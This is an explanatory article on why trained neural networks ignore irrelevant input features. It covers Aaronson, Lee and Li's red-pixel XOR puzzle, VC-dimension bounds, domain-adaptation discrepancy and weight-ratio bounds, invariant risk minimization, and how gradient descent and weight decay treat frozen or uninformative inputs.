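# Why trained neural networks ignore irrelevant features, and what can be proved about it

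## The red-pixel puzzle and the learning theory behind it

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes the colour values of a photo's pixels, multiplies and adds them through several layers of weights, and outputs a label such as "cat" or "dog". To train one, engineers collect photos with the correct labels and adjust the weights to make the network's labels match them. The network's training error is the share of those photos it still gets wrong. A network generalises if it also has low error on photos it was not trained on.

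Whether it does depends a good deal on where the new photos come from. Statisticians treat a source of data as a probability distribution, which specifies how likely each possible photo is. The training photos come from the training distribution, and the photos the network has to work on afterwards come from the test distribution. Low error on test data from a different distribution than the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. Outside the laboratory the two distributions nearly always differ, since cameras, seasons and lighting change. Some of these differences ruin a network's performance and many have no effect, so it would be good to have a theory of which differences matter.

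A learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules from which it chooses. For a neural network, this is every function that some setting of the weights produces. The usual way to choose one is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and then repeats two steps many thousands of times. It computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss (a smooth stand-in for training error), then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers often add weight decay, which penalizes large weights by shrinking every weight by a small proportion at each step.

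### Two rules that fit the same photos

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs very accurately on photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. Nobody seriously expects it to have trouble with photos whose top-left pixel is yellow. But as Aaronson, Lee and Li point out in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), classical learning theory does not rule out that the network will label every cat in these new photos a dog and every dog a cat.

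Let x be the animal (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog) and y the pixel (0 for red, 1 for yellow). We want the network to learn the rule that outputs x, but it could instead learn the rule that outputs x XOR y. XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Every training photo has a red pixel, so y is 0, x XOR y equals x, and both rules fit all the training data. When the pixel is yellow, x XOR y equals 1 − x, so the unwanted rule gets every photo wrong, while random guessing would get about half right. Adding a million more red-pixel photos to the training data would not help, because both rules would fit those too.

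Aaronson and colleagues note that a neural network can represent the two rules almost equally easily. Both rules require computing x from the pixels, which is the hard part, and the XOR rule needs only a handful of extra weights to flip the answer according to one more pixel. The XOR rule may be bizarre, but if training reliably avoids it, the reason must be something other than the difficulty of representing it.

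The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed essentially the same problem in 1946, as the "new riddle of induction". In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" means blue until that date and green thereafter. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far was both green and grue, so the evidence that emeralds are green is equally evidence that they are grue. As a learning problem, the grue rule is an XOR rule in which y records whether the date has passed. A natural objection is that the definition of "grue" includes an unnecessary date. Goodman answered that people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would have to define "green" as "grue until 2030, and bleen thereafter", and would think the date in that definition unnecessary. Philosophers have replied to this in several ways, which matter later for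 judging how much the theorems explain. Goodman's argument also applies to the classifier. If z is the output of the XOR rule, then x equals z XOR y, so the ordinary cat-or-dog rule looks complicated in a hypothesis class built around z. A learner that favoured short expressions in that vocabulary would pick the wrong rule.

### Where the question came from

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who has spent most of his career on quantum computing. OpenAI recruited him for its safety work in 2022, after the head of its safety group read his blog. In 2023 he told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that deep learning had enormous amounts of data but a mathematical theory for almost none of its success, whereas quantum computing had developed with a clear theory and hardly any experiments.

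The puzzle appears in Aaronson's slides for *Reform AI Alignment*, a talk he gave in Montenegro in spring 2023. He listed a theory of OOD generalisation among the places where near-term progress seemed possible, and described grue as a simple scenario "already beyond 1980s learning theory". He suggested that the key was sparsity, a preference for rules that depend on few inputs, and thought that the network's architecture and weight decay enforce it. He returned to the subject on 29 October 2025, at an alignment workshop of the UK AI Safety Institute. In the write-up, *Theory and AI Alignment*, he asked whether anyone could prove theorems that explain successful OOD generalisation as the theorems of the 1980s explained generalisation within one distribution. He offered sparsity and the maximum-margin principle (choose the boundary farthest from the training examples) as candidates, and argued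 that AI alignment is itself an OOD problem. His paper with Lee and Li followed in March 2026; according to its acknowledgements, the work began while he was at OpenAI.

### The theorem of 1989

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) contains the central result of the 1980s theory. It builds on Leslie Valiant's model of learning from examples and on earlier statistical work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

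If a hypothesis class is so rich that it contains a rule to fit every possible labelling of the training points, then finding a rule that fits the actual labels is no evidence of learning. The VC dimension measures this richness. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some rule in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

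An interval rule labels a number 1 if it lies inside some interval and 0 if it lies outside. For any two points on a line, there is an interval that contains neither, one that contains only the left, one that contains only the right, and one that contains both, so the class of interval rules shatters the pair. It can't shatter three points, since no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2. For half-spaces in n dimensions (everything on one side of a flat boundary) it is n + 1, and for the class of all finite unions of intervals it is infinite.

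Now fix a probability distribution P over inputs, and let the true rule belong to a class of finite VC dimension d. Draw m inputs independently from P, with their true labels. Blumer and colleagues proved, under a mild technical condition on the class, that if

m ≥ max( (4/ε) log(2/δ), (8d/ε) log(13/ε) ),

with logarithms to base 2, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class that fits all m examples has error at most ε. For intervals, with ε at 10% and δ at 5%, the formula gives 1,124 examples. They also proved a converse: if the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size suffices for all distributions and all true rules in the class.

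This theorem holds for every P, so the learner does not need to know anything about the source of its data. It also holds for any learner that returns a rule consistent with the sample from the class, however it chooses among the consistent rules. The guarantee is the same for gradient descent, exhaustive search and picking the first consistent rule on an alphabetical list.

The place where the theorem depends on a single distribution is easiest to see when the class contains only finitely many rules, say N of them. The proof then takes a few lines:

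1. Consider a bad rule, one with error above ε. The inputs on which it disagrees with the true rule form a region, and the probability of that region under P is more than ε.
2. The bad rule fits the sample only if all m draws miss the region. The chance of this is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the sample is at most N·e^(−εm). This falls to δ or below once m reaches (1/ε) ln(N/δ).

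The move from the first step to the second assumes that two probabilities are equal. A rule's error is the probability that a *test* input lands in the region of disagreement, and its risk of exposure is the probability that a *training* input lands there. These are equal when training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so a rule that is often wrong is likely to make a mistake on the training sample. If training inputs come from P and test inputs from a different distribution Q, the two probabilities can differ by as much as 1. The rules x and x XOR y disagree on exactly the photos with a yellow top-left pixel. Such photos have probability 0 under P and, if the pixel is yellow throughout testing, probability 1 under Q. The chance that m training photos all miss the region of disagreement is (1 − 0)^m, which is 1 for every m.

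(The proof for infinite classes is longer and relies on the same assumption in another guise. Blumer and colleagues imagine a second sample of m points from P and observe that all orderings of the combined 2m points are then equally likely. A region that the first half misses completely and the second half hits often must be a freak of the ordering, hence rare. If the second half came from yellow-pixel photos, the orderings would not be equally likely, and there would be nothing freakish about it.)

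The theorem still holds in the red-pixel case. If the hypothesis class contains only the two rules x and x XOR y, and ε and δ are both 1%, the finite-class bound requires 530 photos. With 99% confidence, any rule that fits those photos is then at least 99% accurate on red-pixel photos. The XOR rule satisfies this guarantee because it is 100% accurate on them. Results of this kind are often called "distribution-free", which can be misleading here because P can be any distribution but must stay the same between training and testing.

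Aaronson and colleagues also point out that the 1980s bound typically can't account for the success of neural networks even within one distribution, because their VC dimension is far too large and their training sets are far too small. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the formula requires about 1.2 billion photos to learn a single half-space in that many dimensions with 1% error. A real network combines a great many such units. This difficulty is separate from the red-pixel puzzle. If a far better measure of richness than the VC dimension reduced the required sample to a few thousand, the red pixel would be just as puzzling, because there no sample is large enough even for a class of two members.

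So we can no longer ignore how the learner chooses a rule, as we could when the training and test data came from the same distribution. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that even with the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the hypothesis class fixed, OOD generalisation will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, depending on which rules the learning algorithm favours by default. An explanation of OOD generalisation therefore has to address those defaults.

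### Frozen, unrelated and spurious features

People call an input feature "irrelevant" in at least three situations, and the red-pixel puzzle belongs to only one of them. A frozen feature has the same value throughout training but may have another at test time, as when a camera fault turns the top-left pixel red in every training photo. An unrelated feature varies in training but carries no information about the label. For example, the pixel might show the wall behind the animal, which is red half the time and yellow half the time for both cats and dogs. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not at test time, as when the photographer put every cat in the training photos in front of a red curtain and every dog in front of a yellow one.

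Assume equal numbers of cats and dogs. The training errors of three candidate rules then come out as follows.

| Top-left pixel in training | Rule x (the animal) | Rule x XOR y | Rule y (the pixel alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen: always red | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Unrelated: red or yellow by chance | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Spurious: red for cats, yellow for dogs | 0% | 50% | 0% |

When a feature is unrelated to the label, the training photos contain counterexamples to the XOR rule. Even if only one photo in twenty had a yellow pixel, a thousand photos would contain about fifty of them. In a small sample, some pixel will still correlate with the label by chance and a network may pick up on it, but more data fixes this.

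With a spurious feature, the XOR rule is also ruled out, but the rule that looks only at the curtain now competes with the intended one. Nobody should be confident that the network will ignore the pixel, because using it lowers the loss. "Red or yellow" is also much simpler to compute than "cat or dog", so a learner biased toward simple rules may well prefer it. More data from the same photographer does not help.

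The frozen feature is unusual because no training photo gives evidence for or against using the pixel. It is easy to confuse with the unrelated feature, since a constant is statistically independent of the label. But a learner is protected from an unrelated feature by that feature's variation, which a frozen feature lacks. Evidence about one case therefore transfers badly to another. An experiment in which networks learn to disregard pixels full of random noise does not explain why they would disregard a pixel that never changed, and a network that mistakes a yellow curtain for a dog is no reason to expect trouble from the camera fault.

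The border between frozen and unrelated features also depends on the amount of data. Suppose the pixel is yellow in one out of every hundred thousand photos, regardless of the animal, which by definition makes it an unrelated feature. In a training set of ten thousand photos, there is still about a 90% chance that the pixel is red in every one, in which case it is effectively frozen for the network trained on them.

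## Why bounds on the distance between distributions say nothing here

The 1989 theorem fails when the test distribution differs from the training distribution, so one might try to measure the difference and add it to the error bound. If the two distributions are close, a rule that does well on one should do nearly as well on the other. This idea belongs to the field of domain adaptation. In a typical problem, a company trains a spam filter on its current users' labelled email and then wants to use it for a new user, whose email is somewhat different and has no labels.

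### The discrepancy bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound of this kind. They first considered the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event at all. That gap has two drawbacks. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences that could never affect a rule in the hypothesis class. So they restricted it to events of the form "rules h and h′ give this input different labels", where h and h′ both belong to the class H. With P as the training distribution and Q as the test distribution, the discrepancy is

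disc(P, Q) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P[h ≠ h′] − Q[h ≠ h′] |,

which lies between 0 and 2. (For infinite classes, read "least upper bound" for "max".) Then every rule h in the class satisfies

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ disc(P, Q) + λ.

Here err_Q(h) is the rule's error on the test distribution and err_P(h) is its error on the training distribution. The last term, λ, is the smallest joint error, err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*), that any rule h* in the class achieves. If λ is large, no rule in the class does well on both distributions, so there is little point in training on P.

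We prove the bound by adding three inequalities. On test inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree, so err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Q[h ≠ h*]. By the definition of the discrepancy, Q[h ≠ h*] ≤ P[h ≠ h*] + ½ disc(P, Q). On training inputs, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so P[h ≠ h*] ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h*).

In the red pixel example, if the class contains both x and x XOR y, the discrepancy is 2, its maximum, because the two rules agree on every training photo and disagree on every test photo. The training error is 0, and so is λ, because the rule x is always right on both distributions. The bound is then err_Q(h) ≤ 0 + 1 + 0, which only guarantees that the test error is at most 100%. Aaronson and colleagues point out that in their example, too, changing a single pixel can make the discrepancy maximal and the bound vacuous.

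Any class that can test the pixel's colour separates the two distributions perfectly, even if it doesn't contain the XOR rule. If it contains "the pixel is yellow" and "always answer cat", those two rules disagree on exactly the yellow-pixel photos. Half-spaces in the two variables x and y, for example, can't express XOR. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the worst half-space that fits the red-pixel photos has a test error of 50% (for example, one that calls every animal with a yellow pixel a dog), but the bound is still 100%.

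When the class does contain the XOR rule, the bound is tight, because it has to hold for every rule in the class and the XOR rule has a test error of 100%. A more refined distance won't help as long as the bound treats all the rules that fit the training data alike. *Transferability in Deep Learning*, a survey from 2022, describes one refinement, the disparity discrepancy, which fixes h as the rule the learner found and lets only h′ vary. If the learner found x, h′ can still be x XOR y, and the term is again as large as it can be.

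Something similar happens with real data. In an earlier version of the theory from 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, trained a program to label words by part of speech on text from the Wall Street Journal and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They described each word by three million yes-or-no features, and a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart so easily that the estimated distance was 1.796 out of a possible 2. Their 2006 bound lacks the factor ½, so a distance of that size puts it far above 100%. The program's actual error on the biomedical text was 25.3%. (They approximated the distance and warn that the result isn't a valid bound on the error, but the mismatch is hard to miss.)

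### Making the distributions look alike

People often use the bound to choose a representation, a transformation of the input that the learner uses instead of the raw input. If the transformed training and test inputs look alike, the discrepancy is small. Ben-David and colleagues tried a method that summarises each word's features by how often they occur together with features common to both kinds of text. It reduced the distance to 0.211 and the error to 21.6%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes more recent methods that train a network on two tasks at once. One part of the network predicts the label, and another predicts whether an input is from the training or test data. Training adjusts the layers they share to make the first prediction more accurate and the second less accurate.

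Deleting the top-left pixel would bring the discrepancy to zero if nothing else about the photos changed. But a method of this kind needs some yellow-pixel photos during training, even if unlabelled, to identify which pixel to delete. The network in the puzzle was trained without any, and we still expect it to succeed.

A representation that makes the distributions look alike can still be very bad for predicting the labels. A random projection of the word features gave a distance of 0.223, about as good as the successful method, but the error rose to 56.1% because the projection destroyed much of the information about the labels. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the representation looks the same in both domains and the training error is small, yet the rule fails on the test distribution.

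In the red pixel example, let the representation be the single number z = x XOR y. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, z is 0 half the time and 1 half the time in both training and testing, so the discrepancy is zero. The rule that outputs z has no training error but gets every test photo wrong. Only the λ term in the bound reflects this failure. λ is now 1, and nobody can measure it without labels from the test distribution.

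### The weight ratio

The discrepancy has another defect even when the pixel varies in training. Suppose the pixel is an unrelated feature that is red in half the training photos, yellow in the other half, and yellow in all the test photos. More data should solve this, but the bound can't fall below 50% no matter how many photos we collect, because "the pixel is yellow" has probability ½ under P and 1 under Q.

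Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner used a measure that handles this case better. In *Domain adaptation* (2012) they asked whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace a sample from the right one. For an event E that has probability at least ε in testing, compare its probability in training with its probability in testing. The weight ratio is the smallest value that this comparison can take:

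ρ(ε) = min of P[E] / Q[E], over all events E with Q[E] ≥ ε.

(Strictly, this is again the greatest lower bound.) It lies between 0 and 1. In the half-red, half-yellow example it is ½, so every event is at least half as likely in training as in testing.

Aaronson and colleagues combine this ratio with the 1989 theorem. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, let the true rule belong to the class, and let ρ(ε) be greater than zero. Their Theorem 2 states that for some constant C, if the number m of training examples satisfies

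m ≥ (C·d / (ε·ρ(ε))) · log(1 / (δ·ε·ρ(ε))),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class that fits all the training examples has *test* error at most ε. To see why, take E to be the region where a bad rule disagrees with the true one. If E has probability at least ε in testing, it has probability at least ε·ρ(ε) in training, so each training example has at least that chance of exposing the bad rule. The rest of the old proof then goes through with ε·ρ(ε) in place of ε.

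This theorem is useful when the troublesome inputs are rare in training. For the two-rule class, the finite-class bound required 530 photos without any shift. If the pixel is yellow in one training photo out of a hundred and in every test photo, the ratio is 1/100 and the same calculation gives about 53,000 photos. If the pixel is yellow in only one training photo out of a hundred thousand, it gives 53 million. More data can make up for a mismatch, but the amount needed grows as the ratio shrinks.

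For the frozen pixel, the ratio is zero because P gives yellow-pixel photos probability 0, so Theorem 2 does not apply. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in most of the cases they care about, because the test distribution often includes inputs that never occur in training. The minimum is taken over every event, including those that concern only a pixel that neither the true rule nor the learned rule uses. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this problem in a separate theorem for sparse rules, which compares the two distributions only on the inputs that the true rule or the learned rule uses.

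### What the impossibility theorems exclude

A better learner might succeed where these bounds fail, especially if it can see the yellow-pixel photos without their labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies such learners, which get a labelled training sample and an unlabelled test sample, each of any size. It considers three assumptions: that the discrepancy is small, that the joint error λ is small, and that each input has the same correct label in training and testing, so only the frequencies of inputs change. The third is called covariate shift.

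The bound implies that small discrepancy and small λ are together enough for learning. Neither is enough alone, even under covariate shift. For every learner, some labelling of the inputs makes its test error at least 50% with probability at least ½.

Their argument for the case of small discrepancy uses a line segment marked at tiny equal steps, with the training inputs on the odd-numbered marks and the test inputs on the even-numbered ones. The class consists of threshold rules, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and every interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even marks, so the discrepancy is tiny. Every training input has the label 0, while the test inputs might all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. No input occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds in either case, and the learner receives the same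 data. Whatever rule it outputs, its test errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so the error is at least 50% in one of them.

The red pixel is the opposite case, with small λ and large discrepancy. Suppose there are two worlds with identical red-pixel photos and labels. In the ordinary world, a photo of a cat with a yellow pixel is correctly labelled "cat". In the other world, the correct labels are swapped whenever the pixel is yellow. The rule x is perfect on both distributions in the ordinary world, and x XOR y is perfect on both in the swapped world, so λ is zero in each. Unlabelled yellow-pixel photos look the same in both worlds, so no learner can do better than 50% on them in both.

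A common remedy, giving extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the test inputs, does no better. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with the same training data and the same unlabelled test inputs. Reweighting cuts the test error from 100% to roughly zero on one task and raises it from zero to roughly 100% on the other. In the frozen-pixel case, no training photo has a yellow pixel, so there is nothing to reweight. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, a follow-up by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also identifies settings in which cheap unlabelled test data can make up most of those examples.

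In each of these theorems, we first fix the learner and then choose a labelling on which it fails. A learner that always prefers x to x XOR y fails in the swapped world but does perfectly well in the ordinary one, which is the world we seem to live in. The theorems rule out only a guarantee that covers both worlds on these assumptions alone. It may still be possible to prove that a particular learner succeeds in the ordinary world, or to prove a guarantee using a different assumption about how the two distributions are related. Ben-David and colleagues end by calling for new assumptions of this kind that capture what experts have in mind when they expect a system to transfer.

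### Several training environments

Another approach is to train on labelled data from several sources and look for whatever stays the same across them. The best-known version is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues developed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to deal with spurious features. Suppose one photographer puts 90% of cats in front of a red curtain and 90% of dogs in front of a yellow one, while a second photographer does so only 70% of the time. The chance that an animal in front of a red curtain is a cat is then 90% in the first set of photos and 70% in the second, but the relation between the animal's shape and its label is the same in both. Ordinary training on the pooled photos may use the curtain wherever it helps. IRM is meant to detect that the curtain's relation to the label changes between the two sets, and so ignore the curtain.

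Formally, a representation Φ and a classifier w, which maps Φ's output to a label, form an invariant predictor if the same w is optimal for every training environment. In common cases, this amounts to requiring that the average label given a value of Φ be the same in every environment, for any value that occurs in all of them. IRM minimizes total training error over the pairs that satisfy this definition.

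The guarantee is much narrower than the idea. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theorem requires both Φ and w to be linear and the training environments to be sufficiently diverse, and the exact optimisation problem is generally infeasible to solve. Diversity matters because if both photographers had used the matching curtain 90% of the time, the curtain's relationship to the label would have been stable across the training data, and nothing in the data would have led the method to reject it.

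A frozen pixel is the extreme case of this failure. Suppose the photos come from a hundred photographers whose cameras all have the same fault, and Φ again outputs z = x XOR y. Then z equals x in every environment, so z = 1 always means a dog. This representation is exactly invariant and has zero training error, as does the intended rule, so IRM's criterion does not favor either one. If even one photographer had a working camera that produced yellow pixels, z would mean the opposite in those photos and IRM would reject it. But ordinary training would reject it too, since the pixel would no longer be frozen.

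In *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) state explicitly what such methods have to assume. They define a feature's variation as how much its behaviour changes between environments, and its informativeness as how well it distinguishes the labels. They call a problem learnable if a fixed "expansion function" can bound every sufficiently informative feature's variation over all environments, given its variation over the available ones. The function must go to zero as the available variation does, so such a feature, if perfectly stable in training, is stable everywhere. They prove upper and lower bounds on the test error of learnable problems.

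By this definition, the red-pixel problem is not learnable if the features under consideration include z and the environments include yellow-pixel photos. The feature z is as informative as possible in training and doesn't vary there, but its meaning reverses when the pixel is yellow, so no expansion function can bound its variation across all the environments. The problem becomes learnable only if we leave z off the list of features. Ye and colleagues take that list as given. A trained network could compute z with a few extra weights, so we need some reason why it would behave as though z were not on the list.

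## What gradient descent does to the weights of an uninformative input

That reason may come from the training procedure. Gradient descent moves a weight only if a small change in it would alter the loss on the training photos. The XOR rule requires particular weights on the top-left pixel, but as long as that pixel is red in every training photo, some of those weights have no effect on the loss.

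### A frozen input, step by step

Consider a network with one hidden layer of units called neurons. Neuron j multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called its bias:

z_j = w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_jn·x_n + b_j.

Neuron j outputs z_j if z_j is positive and 0 otherwise, a function called ReLU. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and the network classifies the input as "dog" if the sum is positive.

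For a given training photo, let δ_j be the rate at which the loss changes as z_j changes. By the chain rule, the gradient on w_ji is the average of δ_j·x_i over the photos, and the gradient on b_j is the average of δ_j. If input i equals c in every photo, c comes out of the average:

gradient on w_ji = c × (gradient on b_j).

This is true at every step and for every batch of photos. Adding more layers doesn't change it, because later layers only affect δ_j. So over all of training, the weight moves exactly c times as far as the bias. If c is 0, the weight stays at its random initial value. If c is anything else, the input acts as a second bias, since only the sum c·w_ji + b_j matters on the training photos.

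In raw RGB values, a red pixel is (1, 0, 0) and a yellow one is (1, 1, 0). Going from red to yellow therefore changes only the green channel, from 0 to 1. The green weight in each neuron still has its initial value, and the yellow pixel adds exactly that value to z_j. (The red channel did serve as a second bias during training, but it is 1 in both cases.)

Nothing else in the network depends on the green weights either, because they were multiplied by 0 throughout training. We could draw new ones after training without changing any training prediction. For the network to compute the XOR rule, the green weights would have to shift the output toward "dog" for cats and toward "cat" for dogs, strongly enough to reverse every answer. Random weights drawn independently of the labels have no tendency to do that.

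A single input has little effect on a neuron at the start of training. A 224-by-224 color photo has 150,528 inputs. If they are all of similar size and the initial weights are independent with the same spread, their weighted sum is typically √150,528 ≈ 388 times as large as one term. Changing one input therefore shifts the sum by about a quarter of a percent of its typical size. Changing a tenth of the inputs, say by turning a black border white, shifts it by about √0.1 ≈ 32%, which could well matter. These are rough estimates, not published measurements, and both percentages double if the inputs change from 0 to 1 and a typical input is about ½.

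Common engineering choices change this result, and the figures here are also rough calculations. Engineers usually normalise pixel values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Suppose the green channel has an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.22 over all positions and photos. The frozen green value is then about −2 instead of 0, so its weight does move during training, about twice as far as the bias and in the opposite direction. At test time the value jumps to 2.5. A single pixel still contributes little to the sum unless the bias has moved much further than the other weights.

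Subtracting each pixel's own average returns the frozen value to exactly 0, but normalising also divides by the standard deviation, which is 0 too, so the software has to handle a division by zero. In an experiment on census data, Aaronson and colleagues left columns with zero standard deviation unscaled. A program that instead adds 0.00001 to every standard deviation would turn the yellow pixel's green value into 100,000, about 258 times the neuron's typical input.

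Weight decay shrinks the green weight even though the loss doesn't depend on it, but it can do so slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0001, each step removes 1/100,000 of the weight, so halving it takes about 69,000 steps. A run of 10,000 steps removes less than a tenth of it.

Adam, a variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. A gradient of exactly 0 still produces no movement. But if the input is frozen at a small non-zero value, the division cancels out the input's size, and the weight moves about as far as the bias does. If a green input is frozen at 1/255, the darkest shade above black, its weight moves 0.4% as far as the bias under ordinary gradient descent and nearly 100% as far under Adam. With Adam, the effect of weight decay also depends on how it is implemented. If the penalty is added to the loss,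 Adam scales up the penalty's tiny gradient too, and the unused weight gets close to zero within about a hundred steps. If the weights are shrunk directly, as in AdamW, the unused weight follows the slow schedule described above.

All of this assumes that each pixel has its own weights. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights at every position, so a frozen pixel shares its weights with pixels that vary.

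### What happens when the unused weights stay random

We can test whether leftover random weights do harm by comparing two learners that differ mainly in whether they keep them, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) did in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over the weights, updates it on the training data to get a posterior distribution, and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior. The usual alternative, maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, finds the single most probable setting of the weights. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, this amounts to ordinary training with weight decay.

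The training data come from MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Many pixels near the edge are black in every image, and Izmailov and colleagues call these dead pixels. They prove that if an input is zero throughout training and its weight is independent of the others under the prior, the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. The dead-pixel weights of every network in the Bayesian average are therefore random draws from the prior, while MAP training sets those weights to zero.

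In a linear model, the random weights cancel out in the average, so the average prediction stays the same. They don't cancel out with ReLU, because a neuron passes on positive shifts and cuts off negative ones.

Izmailov and colleagues sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. They report the following accuracies for a fully connected network.

| Test images | MAP training | Bayesian average |
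|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Added stripes | 34.1% | 34.8% |

(The original labels the first column of results "CIFAR-10", apparently by mistake, since the network was trained on MNIST.) A larger network showed a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos. The Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than MAP on clean photos, but on heavily pixelated ones it got 44% right, while MAP got 69%.

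Noise also damages the pixels that show the digit, so these results alone don't prove that the unused weights are the cause. Izmailov and colleagues ran a more specific test, adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, and then only along the 50 in which they vary most. The MAP network was very robust to the first kind of noise and the Bayesian average was not, whereas the second kind affected both similarly. They also designed a prior that forces weights to be small along directions with little variation. This prior raised the Bayesian accuracy of a convolutional network under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but it hardly helped with fog or brightness, which shift the average pixel value and so cause a different problem for convolutional filters.

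An ordinary network trained without weight decay also keeps its random initial weights on dead pixels, but Izmailov and colleagues found that such networks were still competitive with regularised ones on corrupted digits. They attribute this to small initial weights. To test this, they trained fully connected networks without weight decay, with initial weights drawn uniformly between −b and b, for values of b from 0.001 to 1. For most corruptions, smaller initial weights gave better accuracy. Adam did about as well as stochastic gradient descent in convolutional networks and somewhat worse in fully connected ones.

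Their informal claim that the MAP prediction doesn't depend on how far a test input departs from its constant training value needs a correction when that constant isn't zero. Their formal proof covers the case where it is zero. For an input frozen at c, the data determine only the sum B = c·w + b, and weight decay minimizes w² + b² for that sum, which gives w = c·b. So weight decay doesn't remove the weight on this input, and changing the input from c to c′ shifts the neuron by (c′ − c)·c·b. If a network has a single frozen input and its value goes from 1 to 0, the neuron loses half of B. The effect is smaller if many constant inputs share that bias.

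Izmailov and colleagues prove that for a network with fixed weights, if a dead pixel takes a large enough value, the predicted class no longer depends on the rest of the picture. On a balanced set of cats and dogs, such a network would give every photo the same label and be wrong half the time, whereas the XOR rule would systematically invert the labels.

This protection does not extend to spurious features. In another experiment, Izmailov and colleagues marked the training digits with ten pixels that matched the label perfectly, then removed the match at test time. The accuracy of a convolutional network with MAP training fell to 48.6%, compared with 64.3% for the Bayesian average. Large weights on these pixels reduced the training loss, and weight decay could only limit their size.

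### Inputs that vary but carry no information

An unrelated feature does produce gradients. To see where they push, take a network with one neuron and no ReLU. Its output is f = a·(w·x + u·s), where x is informative and s is unrelated. Assume that s averages zero and is uncorrelated with both x and the label y. With the squared loss ½(f − y)², the gradient on u is the average of (f − y)·a·s. The terms with x and y average out, leaving a²·u·E[s²], where E[s²] is the average of s². A step with learning rate η thus replaces u by

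(1 − η·a²·E[s²])·u.

For a small enough learning rate, the weight shrinks by a constant proportion at each step as long as a stays the same. Any contribution from s adds noise to the prediction, so removing it lowers the loss. If s is frozen at 0, then E[s²] is 0 and the weight doesn't change.

Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, proved a version of this for fully connected linear networks of any depth. ("Support" is their word for the inputs that the target depends on.) They compared full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, with mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples at a time. In their first theorem, one step multiplies the first-layer weight of an unrelated input by

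1 − η·A·E[s²] for full-batch descent, and

1 − η·A·E[s²] − (η²/2B)·A²·q² for mini-batch SGD, on average over the choice of batches.

Here A measures how strongly the later layers use that neuron, B is the batch size, and q reflects how much s² varies over the data. The extra shrinkage comes from random differences between batches. If one batch multiplies a weight by 1 − α + δ and the next by 1 − α − δ, the product is (1 − α)² − δ², which is less than the (1 − α)² from two average batches. Halving the batch size doubles the extra term.

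Shrinkage in the first layer depends on A, and training may drive A to zero before the first-layer weights have shrunk. Once the later layers ignore a neuron's output, its incoming weights no longer affect the loss, so they stop changing. Beneventano and colleagues analyze this for diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, one per layer. Full-batch descent drives the product of the weights in each unrelated input's chain to zero, but usually because some later weight goes to zero. The probability that the first-layer weight goes to zero for all k unrelated inputs is less than 1/depth^k. For two layers and ten unrelated inputs, that is less than one in a thousand.

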